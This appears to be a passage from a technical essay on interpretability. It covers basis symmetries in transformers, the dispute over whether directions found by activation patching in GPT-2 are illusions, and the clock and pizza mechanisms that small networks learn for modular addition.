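They tested the candidate on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For each concept, they took pairs of words that differ in it, such as "king" and "queen", and computed the difference between the two words' vectors. These differences pointed in a common direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but less so for related concepts such as verb forms. When they added the vector for male versus female to the context "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely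 next word, and at the largest strength "king" was no longer among the top five.

The near-perpendicularity is weak evidence, though. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that it occurs practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and multiplying by the inverse covariance evens out any tilt the word vectors share. The steering experiments are a better test, because a different inner product would have produced a different steering vector. But they concern only the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to intermediate layers, where researchers usually run DAS.

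### Where a nonlinearity fixes the axes

We have less freedom to insert *A* when a nonlinear function sits between the two layers. ReLU, for example, acts on each coordinate separately. If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. If we apply ReLU first, we get (1, 0), which the rotation takes to (0.71, 0.71). Because the order matters, applying the inverse rotation after the ReLU doesn't undo a rotation before it.

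The matrices that cancel are the invertible matrices *A* for which some matrix *B* satisfies ReLU(*Az*) = *B* ReLU(*z*) for all *z*. When every entry of *z* is negative, the right side is 0, so the left side must be 0 too, which requires *A* to have no negative entries. Inputs with only positive entries then show that *B* equals *A*. If a row of *A* had two positive entries, *p* and *q*, an input with 1/*p* and −1/*q* in the corresponding positions and 0 elsewhere would make that row's output 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Since *A* is invertible, each row therefore has exactly one positive entry, and *A* can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

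The neurons' axes are then a privileged basis. One can still describe the layer with rotated axes, but the nonlinearity mixes those coordinates. Other nonlinearities allow different changes of basis without changing the network's output. Zhao and colleagues list sign flips for tanh, and all rotations for functions that only rescale the whole vector by a factor depending on its length. They also note that particular weights can allow extra changes. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input weight is 0 outputs 0 whether its bias is 0 or −1, although no positive rescaling turns one bias into the other. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) reports that a method for learning output-preserving transformations approximately recovered changes of hidden basis in a linear network and positive rescalings in a ReLU network.

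Even with fixed axes, which directions are perpendicular depends on how each neuron is scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling the first neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the output, but it turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. So the orthogonal patch depends on a scale that the network's function doesn't determine.

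### Through a transformer, place by place

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The MLP's hidden units pass through an elementwise nonlinearity, so they have a privileged basis. GPT-2 uses a smooth relative of ReLU that rules out even positive rescaling, so the units can only be reordered. Some newer models use gated MLPs, which multiply the result, unit by unit, by the output of another matrix. One can rescale that other output and compensate in the next matrix, but still not mix the units.

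The residual stream has no such function acting on it directly. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, give the usual argument that every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a linear map, so one could transform the stream by any invertible matrix and absorb the change into the weights. Normalisation layers restrict which matrices work. Zhang and Sennrich's *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root mean square (its length, up to a constant factor) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gain can be absorbed into the next weight matrix, which leaves only the division.

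Dividing by length commutes with rotations, because rotations preserve length, but it doesn't commute with stretching. If we double the first coordinate of (3, 4), divide by the new length and then halve the first coordinate, the result is 0.69 times what plain normalisation gives. For (4, 3) the factor is 0.59. Because the factor depends on the input, no fixed matrix can correct for a general change of basis. Scaling the whole stream by one positive number is harmless.

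*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that applying any rotation *Q* to the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm can leave the network's output unchanged, if the weights are adjusted to match. The adjusted network multiplies the word embeddings by *Q*, so the stream starts out rotated. Every matrix that reads from the stream first applies the inverse of *Q*, so the inside of each block receives the same numbers as before. Every matrix that writes to the stream applies *Q* to its output, so the additions stay in rotated coordinates, and the output layer undoes *Q* at the end. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that *Q* need not commute with the nonlinearities inside the blocks, because it cancels before reaching them.

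The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the preceding weight matrices and the gains into the following ones, leaving RMSNorm. In the resulting stream, the dot product is, up to scale, the only inner product that every rotation preserves, so an orthogonal patch is the same intervention in all the equivalent networks related by rotation. The dot product is therefore a consistent choice, but this doesn't show that the rest of the information lies perpendicular to the variable being patched.

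Inside an attention head, the choice of basis is much freer. The head computes a query vector *q* at one position and a key vector *k* at another, and the attention weight depends on these vectors only through their dot product. Multiplying every query by Λ and every key by Λ⁻ᵀ, for any invertible matrix Λ, leaves the dot product unchanged. The value vectors, which carry the information to be moved, can also be multiplied by any invertible matrix. The head only forms weighted averages of them over positions and then applies an output matrix, which can absorb the inverse.

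Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that standard multi-head attention has no further symmetries for weights in general position, apart from reordering the heads. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. This agrees with the total of 1,179,648 from two free 64-by-64 matrices for each of 12 heads in 12 layers. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the symmetry transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, and other transformations caused large errors.

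Models such as LLaMA and Qwen use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position in the text. Λ must commute with these rotations, so it can only rotate and scale each pair as a whole. The architecture therefore picks out a set of planes but no axes within them. The table gives the degrees of freedom for a model with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

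| Place | Changes that preserve the function | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer, 3,072 units | Reordering; with ReLU, also positive rescaling | 0; with ReLU, 3,072 |
| Residual stream, 768 dimensions, after moving the linear parts of the normalisation | One rotation for the whole model, and an overall scale | 294,528 + 1 |
| Queries and keys of one head, 64 dimensions | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 |
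| The same with rotary embeddings | Turning and scaling each pair | 64 |
| Values of one head, 64 dimensions | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 |

Even with rotary embeddings, one can stretch the pairs by different amounts, so angles between keys are arbitrary. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. They don't dispute that the method works in practice, only that these cosines explain the computation. As a replacement they suggest the squared distance

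$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbb{E}[qq^{\mathsf T}]\,(k_1-k_2),$$

the average squared change in the attention score when one key takes the other's place. Like the inner product of Park and colleagues, it comes from the model's own vectors and so changes along with the basis. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) goes further and proposes to rewrite transformers entirely in quantities that no such change affects.

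### Outliers in a stream that should have no axes

The coordinates of the residual stream differ statistically, although they should look alike if no operation refers to them. Dettmers had reported that some coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates reached absolute values above 6.

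They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation would look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and after a random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3. They note that a kurtosis of 3 would not rule out a preferred basis, since it could also arise if the features themselves followed bell curves.

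LayerNorm seemed the obvious cause of the heavy tails, but replacing it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain left them at least as heavy. Rounding in computer arithmetic was another possible cause, so Elhage and colleagues tested it by multiplying a random rotation into all the weights of the trained model. The test loss, about 3.02, changed by less than it does between random seeds. This experiment shows that one can rotate the residual stream and the weights together, even though the coordinates have unusual statistics. A forum post on content-based privilege in transformer residual streams wrongly takes their work to show that one can't.

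They then trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models reached the same loss as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the axes in which the layers compute. When each read and write had its own rotation, only small traces remained. The alignment seems to build up when many layers work in the same axes, and the model doesn't need it to perform well.

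The remaining candidate was the optimiser. Adam, the usual method for training language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the direction of steepest descent for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) whatever the axes. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, so it moves along (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same descent direction has coordinates (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1) in those axes, which is (1.41, 0) in the original ones. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that Adam's scaling commutes with sign flips and rescalings of individual coordinates, so the discrepancy arises only when a change of axes mixes coordinates.

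Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam after ruling out other explanations. A follow-up forum post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, describes a direct test that compares ordinary training with rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back. The two procedures produce the same model under plain stochastic gradient descent but different models under Adam. Caples, who co-wrote the post, adds that Adam "somehow" makes features line up with the axes, so the mechanism remains unexplained even if Adam is the cause. Engineers remove the outliers with rotations that leave a model's output unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models this way so that 4-bit numbers can represent their activations.

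### Preferred axes and stored meaning

Meaningful variables need not lie along privileged axes. In the hand-built equality network from the first section, the later layers use only the sum of the first two neurons, so `same_left` lies along (1, 1), between the two axes that ReLU privileges. In the trained network, a learned rotation fitted much better than any assignment of whole neurons that Geiger and colleagues tried. ReLU restricts how a layer produces its values, but the next weight matrix takes weighted sums of them, which can pick out any direction. The outliers in the residual stream are even less of a guide to meaning, since models trained without them performed just as well.

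Directions in the stream can play different roles even when the choice of basis is free, because rotating the weights carries each direction's role along with it. To shrink models, Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream at each block to order its axes from most to least variation in the activations, then deleted the last ones. With up to 25% of the parameters removed, LLaMA-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on tasks without examples in the prompt, and Phi-2 kept 90%. Any rotation would have preserved the original models, but deleting the same number of randomly oriented axes would have removed more of the variation in the stream.

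Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so their geometry is a fact about the trained model. They accept this but ask anyone who draws a more general conclusion to first show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs.

In the copying network, the label "dormant" depends on the choice of basis, while "disconnected" does not. A disconnected direction *v* has *w*₂·*v* = 0 in every basis, because *w*₂ changes like a probe and *v* like a vector, and the changes cancel. For a dormant direction, *v*·*h* must be constant, but *v* and *h* both change like vectors, so stretching the axes can make a dormant direction active without changing what the network computes.

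## Is a direction that works through an inactive pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate a problem in language models and use the copying network to illustrate it. In that network, patching along *v*, an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, makes the output follow the source. They argue that when a search such as DAS returns such a mixture in a real model, the patch switches on a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs, and so creates a variable that the model wasn't using. They call this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues reject the label and regard such directions as discoveries about how a network represents things.

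### Name position in GPT-2 Small

The main experiment uses a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. An earlier analysis by Kevin Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small solves the task mostly with attention heads. At the last word, four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

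The variable to locate is therefore the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues patch between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. Suppose the base is the prompt above and the source begins "Then, John and Mary". The repeated name comes second in the base and first in the source, so a successful patch should make the model avoid the base's first name, "Mary", and answer "John". Both prompts normally lead to "Mary", so the patch can't have produced "John" by copying the source's answer.

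They used DAS to find one direction in the 3,072 hidden units of the MLP in layer 8 and another in the 768-dimensional residual stream after that layer, both at the last word. Both locations lie between the heads that write the position and the heads that read it. But the earlier analysis had found no significant contribution from this MLP, so a direction there that seemed to carry the position would be suspect. The test prompts used a sentence template, names, objects and places that didn't occur in training.

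The measure of success is based on logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here the right name leads the wrong one by 3.3 on average, or about 27 to 1. Makelov and colleagues report the share of this lead that a patch removes:

$$\text{share removed} = 1-\frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}.$$

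At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely. The paper also reports how often the patched model outputs the wrong name, which is the IIA for this variable.

### Null space, row space and the test

The MLP's hidden units affect the rest of the model only through a weight matrix *W*, which turns 3,072 numbers into 768. The null space of *W* is the set of hidden directions that *W* maps to zero. It has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, and every direction in it is causally disconnected. The row space is the set of directions perpendicular to the null space. Any direction *v* can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a part in the null space, *v*<sub>null</sub>, and a part in the row space, *v*<sub>row</sub>.

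If Δ is the difference between the source's and the base's hidden activations, patching along *v* changes the MLP's output by

$$\big(\Delta\cdot v_{\text{null}}+\Delta\cdot v_{\text{row}}\big)\,W v_{\text{row}}.$$

The null-space part can therefore contribute to how far the patch moves the activation, although only the row-space part of the movement reaches the output. One way to test whether the patch's effect depends on the null-space part is to remove *v*<sub>null</sub> and patch along *v*<sub>row</sub> alone. If the effect survives, the null-space part wasn't necessary, but if it disappears, the effect depended on variation that doesn't normally affect the model's output.

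In the residual stream, no direction lies in the null space of every later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the query matrices of three heads that read the position. These matrices together respond to 192 of the 768 dimensions.

| What is patched | MLP: share removed | MLP: IIA | Residual stream: share removed | Residual stream: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
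| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

On a prompt with the average lead, patching this direction removes 46.7% of the lead, which lowers the odds in favor of the right name from 27:1 to about 6:1. Yet patching the whole hidden layer, which includes this direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Patching only the row-space part of the direction has less than a third of the full direction's effect. In the residual stream, all three corresponding patches work.

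Other checks favour the residual-stream direction. It has 91% of its length in the space that the three heads read, compared with about half for a random direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names is 0.78. Among all heads and MLPs, only the four position-writing heads contribute differently to the residual-stream direction for the two name orders. The MLP's output normally carries little information about name order along the direction the three heads read, but after the patch it differs strongly between the two orders.

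A single direction might be too small to capture what the MLP represents, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100 dimensions. The share removed rose to 62% and the IIA to 13%. They then split each of the 100 directions into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. The share removed fell to 17% and the IIA to 2%, even though this subspace contains the original 100 directions. In the copying network, too, patching *v* works but patching the plane that contains both *e*₁ and *e*₂ does nothing.

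They also tried an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of similar size. Replacing the real MLP with it might have damaged the model's text, so they added to the real MLP's output only the change that a patch made in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. This is their best evidence that the direction depends little on what the MLP has learned.

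### Facts, patches and edits

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). It used pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and applied DAS to find a direction in an MLP's hidden layer that would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Across 40 pairs, the directions often succeeded, but their row-space parts did not, and patching the whole hidden layer had a negligible effect on the two answers' logits.

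These patches are closely related to rank-one edits, a way of editing facts permanently. A rank-one edit adds a matrix *ab*ᵀ to *W*, so a hidden activation *x* produces the extra output (*b*·*x*)*a*. This output always points along *a*, and *b* determines how much of it appears. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, chooses *a* and *b* so that the model gives a new answer about one subject while its other outputs change as little as possible.

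Now take a patch from the Colosseum prompt, with hidden activation *u*<sub>B</sub>, into the Eiffel Tower prompt, with hidden activation *u*<sub>A</sub>. It adds to the MLP's output the vector

$$\big((u_B-u_A)\cdot v\big)\,Wv.$$

If *a* equals this vector and *b*·*u*<sub>A</sub> = 1, the edit adds the same vector as the patch at that word. So every patch along one direction has a rank-one edit with the same effect at that word. The edit also acts on every other word, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the result.

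Conversely, in layers 20 to 35, a generalised patch, whose direction need not have length 1, closely approximated the ROME edits. Without its null-space part, the patch barely raised the probability of the new answer, with every score below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means certainty in the new answer.

This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. An edit is supposed to change the model, so using an inactive pathway is not a flaw in ROME. But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

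### Why the effect should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions wherever an MLP lies between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. Their argument requires the MLP's hidden layer to have one direction that can produce the signal and another that varies with it.

The first exists because *W* has full rank, which they checked in GPT-2 Small. For any residual stream direction that later components read, some combination of hidden units makes the MLP write along it.

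The second requires the signal to survive in the null space. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its input contains the signal, but the nonlinearity could destroy it. They compared the geometry of activations before the nonlinearity with their geometry afterwards, inside the null space. In every layer except the first, a straight-line fit explained about 80% or more of the variation in inner products between differences of activations. They also added or subtracted a vector in a random direction of the residual stream and trained a classifier to tell from the hidden units which they had done. The classifier was right 87% of the time when the vector was 1% as long as the activation, and 99.6% of the time when it was 10% as long.

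This argument hardly depends on what the MLP has learned, which fits the result with random weights. If the argument is right, a search will find a direction that appears to carry the signal in every MLP along the way. Probably not all of these MLPs are really involved, since studies of particular tasks have usually found that most MLPs contribute little. But the evidence covers only two tasks in two models of the GPT-2 family, so the claim that the effect is common remains a prediction.

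### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues first object that activation differences between real inputs need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix. In GPT-2's MLP, a difference in a random direction would have three quarters of its squared length in that null space. A patch that copies real variation will therefore usually copy some that has no effect on the matrix's output. They argue that a criterion that counts this as an illusion will reject good explanations as well as bad ones.

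They show this with *e*₃, the direction that everyone agrees carries the signal in the copying network as originally drawn. Patching along its row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), takes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test removes 80% of the effect of a direction that is supposed to be faithful.

They next object to the MLP experiment. GPT-2 Small gets more than 90% of these prompts right, but the direction in the MLP reaches an IIA of only about 4%. They reproduced this figure, along with about 70% in the residual stream, and conclude that DAS failed to find any relevant structure in the MLP. They also warn that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the logit difference without changing the answer.

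That warning is correct, but it fits this case poorly, because the model's output is far from a tie between answers. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters for a single component, since four heads write the position and several read it. Wu and colleagues' own results support this argument. No single head in layer 8 has an IIA above about 0%, and the two most important heads together stay below 20%, although the layer's whole attention output reaches 48%. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a component is uninvolved.

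They also report a result that bears more directly on the MLP: a single direction in its output, after *W* has discarded everything in the null space, has an IIA of 0% in every layer. Both groups agree that this MLP carries little or no information about name position, but they disagree about whether the 46.7% would mislead anyone. A researcher who insists on an IIA close to the model's accuracy would have dismissed the direction that scored 46.7%, but the same rule would accept *v* in the copying network, where *v* has an IIA of 1.

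For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object to how the directions were trained. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Passing this test shows at most that the network matches an algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues expect many directions to pass such a weak test. They would train each direction on many examples and test it on others.

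The objection is strong, and a figure in the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' illusion paper supports it. The figure shows a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the null-space part of the direction and the difference between the two subjects' activations. So the null-space part is largely specific to those two subjects and would hardly transfer to others. But the objection doesn't apply to the results on ROME, which don't depend on directions trained by DAS.

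Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of that conference version, which describes the effect as strongest "when overfitting to a small dataset". Overfitting can't fully explain the effect in the name task, because the MLP direction worked on new names and a new template.

### The row-space test worked by hand

In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales the two parts of a direction to length 1, and that this would make *e*₃ look even more illusory. The copying network is small enough to check this. Apart from the 20% for *e*₃, the figures below are calculated here and appear in neither paper.

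The output weights are *w*₂ = (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line along *w*₂ and the null space is the plane perpendicular to it. The row-space part of a direction *v* is (*v*·*w*₂)*w*₂/5. If we patch along this vector without rescaling it, the rule from the second section gives

$$\frac{(v\cdot w_2)^2}{5}$$

as the share of the full change from *x* to *x*′. For *e*₃, *v*·*w*₂ is 1 and the share is 20%. For (1, 1, 0)/√2, the supposedly illusory direction, *v*·*w*₂ is √2 and the share is 40%.

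Rescaling each direction's row-space part to length 1 increases these shares, because its length enters the patch twice, once when we measure the gap between base and source and once when we move the activation. The row-space part of *e*₃ has length √0.2, so rescaling multiplies its effect by 5, from 20% to 100%. For (1, 1, 0)/√2, the factor is 2.5, which also gives 100%, so the footnote is wrong.

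| Direction | Kept without rescaling | Kept with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₃ | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 40% | 100% |
| *w*₁/√2, along which real activations vary | 10% | 100% |
| *w*₂/√5, along which the output reads | 100% | 100% |

Without rescaling, the test ranks the illusory direction above *e*₃, and the direction along which real activations vary comes last. For any direction that passes the patching test in this network, the share kept is the squared cosine of its angle with the output weights *w*₂, which is a poor guide to whether the network uses the direction.

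The row space is a single line, so all directions outside the null space have the same row-space part once we rescale that part to length 1, and they all get the same test result. Even *e*₂, which does nothing when patched by itself, has a row-space part that passes perfectly.

In GPT-2's MLP the row space has 768 dimensions, so a direction can fail the rescaled test, and the MLP direction did. Its row-space part has a length of about 0.75, so rescaling multiplied that part's effect by about 1.8, but it still kept only 29% of the original effect (13.5 out of 46.7). Without rescaling it would have kept about 16%, assuming the logit difference responds proportionally, which would have been hard to distinguish from the 20% for *e*₃. The *e*₃ example is therefore a good argument against the test without rescaling, but not against the rescaled test that Makelov and colleagues ran.

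### Where one component ends

The copying network can also reproduce the GPT-2 result if we treat its first two hidden units as the MLP's hidden layer and the third as the residual stream that bypasses it. The MLP's output weights are then (0, 2), so *e*₁ spans its null space and *e*₂ its row space. The row-space part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 now points along *e*₂. The activation along *e*₂ is 0 on every input, so patching it does nothing, with or without rescaling. Patching the whole component, meaning the first two units together, does nothing either. This is a clean version of the pattern in GPT-2's MLP, where patching the direction works but patching its row-space part or the whole component doesn't. The test doesn't apply to *e*₃ because it lies outside the component.

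The result of the test thus depends on where we draw the boundary. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the copying network makes the illusory direction look faithful, but they say that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream or with the outputs of attention heads. Researchers have found that these components tend to do different jobs. For example, attention heads do much of the moving and comparing of words in a prompt, while MLPs seem to matter more for recalling facts. Axes that mix these components would probably give more complicated explanations.

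This is a reasonable ground for preferring one description, but not a proof. The architecture separates an MLP's hidden units from the residual stream, since only the hidden units pass through the nonlinearity. But Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that explanations in terms of whole components needn't take precedence over those in terms of subspaces. They also concede that calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous" if we allow axes that cross the boundary between the hidden units and the residual stream.

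They also consider whether the MLP contains two directions that carry the position and cancel each other. This is conceivable, since some attention heads do work against others. They think it unlikely here because the effect appears even with random weights, and because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. Wu and colleagues say a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". That phrase could describe a direction whose effect the model never uses on normal inputs, but it would still be wrong to say the model gets its answer from that direction.

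### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves a result that makes cancellation easier to assess. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the resulting changes in the output sum to the change from patching the whole activation, as long as the changes are small enough for the rest of the network to respond linearly. This holds exactly in the copying network, which is why the products for any three perpendicular axes add up to 1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

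One of their examples reduces the dispute to two dimensions. Suppose the input changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole activation does nothing. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 moves the activation by (½, ½) and changes the output by ½, while patching along the perpendicular direction moves it by (½, −½) and changes the output by −½. The apparent cancellation between two opposed mechanisms arises only because we chose axes at 45 degrees. In the original axes, the first coordinate is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because the input doesn't change it. Tanyel and Ayvaz identify this as the form of the illusion, and note that Wu and colleagues dispute that reading.

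The sum rule, applied to the GPT-2 results, implies that the directions perpendicular to the one DAS found in the MLP together contribute about −55% (−8 minus 46.7). This figure is rough because GPT-2 isn't linear.

The training objective also affects which direction the search finds. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to maximise the logit difference in favour of the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that an objective which always rewards a larger effect favours directions whose effect exceeds that of replacing the whole state. In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, they trained DAS on the state just before the output with cross-entropy, a standard loss with a similar tendency. The resulting direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, when only the objective was changed, to match the effect of replacing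 the input, the learned direction's effect came close to that value.

Therefore, if patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, this is a sign that the search for the direction added some of the effect. This alone isn't enough to decide whether the direction is an illusion, because the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than its whole-activation patch (140.7% against 123.6%) and passed the other checks.

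## Do separately trained networks compute the same function by different mechanisms?

The copying network has one set of weights and several correct descriptions. Two networks trained separately on the same task may actually work differently. The two situations are easy to confuse because both give us two accounts of how the task gets done. Comparing the networks' output scores can distinguish them in some cases. A change of basis preserves every output number, so if two networks give the same answers but their output scores follow different patterns, one can't be the other written in different coordinates.

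The best-studied example is addition modulo a number *p*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives *a* and *b*, scores every possible answer *c*, and outputs the one with the highest score.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with *p* = 59. They describe two mechanisms, both of which begin by placing each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency.

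In the clock mechanism, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network multiplies coordinates of the two points:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\sin wb+\sin wa\,\cos wb.$$

This adds the two angles. The dot product of the result with (cos *wc*, sin *wc*) gives the score for *c*,

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. Attention can supply the multiplication, because it multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another.

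The pizza mechanism averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}2,\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}2\Big).$$

It lies on a line through the centre at half the angle we want, on one side or the other depending on the sign of the first factor. The network has to double the angle and discard the sign. It can do both with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. For a midpoint (*m*₁, *m*₂), the two quantities

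$$|m_1|-|m_2| \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|m_1+m_2|-|m_1-m_2|}{\sqrt2}$$

approximate the cosine and sine of *w*(*a*+*b*), both shrunk by the same factor. The score is then roughly

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Trained networks use a more complicated version of the approximation, but Zhong and colleagues regard the factor in front as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza algorithm.

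On a 12-hour dial, where each hour is 30 degrees, 10 + 3 = 1. The number 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1). The clock's two products give (0.87, 0.5), the exact position of 1. The pizza's midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), and the absolute values turn it into about (0.18, 0.09), which is at 27 degrees, close to the 30 degrees of 1. The scores are 0.21 for 1, 0.18 for 12 and 0.17 for 2, so the right answer scores highest by a small margin.

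The margin is small because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the dial. Here are the scores that the two formulas give to the correct answer for four sums.

| Sum on the dial | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, both midpoints are at the centre of the dial, so the pizza algorithm cannot produce different answers for the two sums, although their correct answers differ.

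With *p* = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. One of the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues studied relied mainly on the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the sum 12 + 2, the factor is 0.03 at frequency 3, 0.13 at frequency 44 and 0.93 at frequency 17, so the network has to rely almost entirely on frequency 17. When the researchers reduced the embeddings to a single circle, this network got 32.8% of sums right. With the first six principal components, which hold three circles, it got 91.4% right. A clock network got every sum right with six components.

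The pizza network also learned a partial remedy, a second set of circles at twice the frequency. Doubling the angles moves two opposite points to the same place, so these circles work best where the first set fails, but they contributed little in the finished network.

### Which networks learn which

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the mechanisms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, tests whether a small change to the embedding of *a* has the same effect on a score as the same change to the embedding of *b*. The pizza mechanism depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two effects are equal. In the clock mechanism, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other, so the two effects generally differ.

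Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same *a*−*b*, divided by the spread of those scores over all pairs. It is near 0 if *a*−*b* determines the score and near 1 if the score does not depend on *a*−*b*.

| Attention | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at a constant | 99.4% | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Ordinary, learned | 33.4% | 0.85 | Clock |

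With constant attention, the network can add embeddings but can't use attention to multiply them. With single circles isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

They then trained networks that mixed constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Their explanation is that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention. They also expect hybrid networks, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

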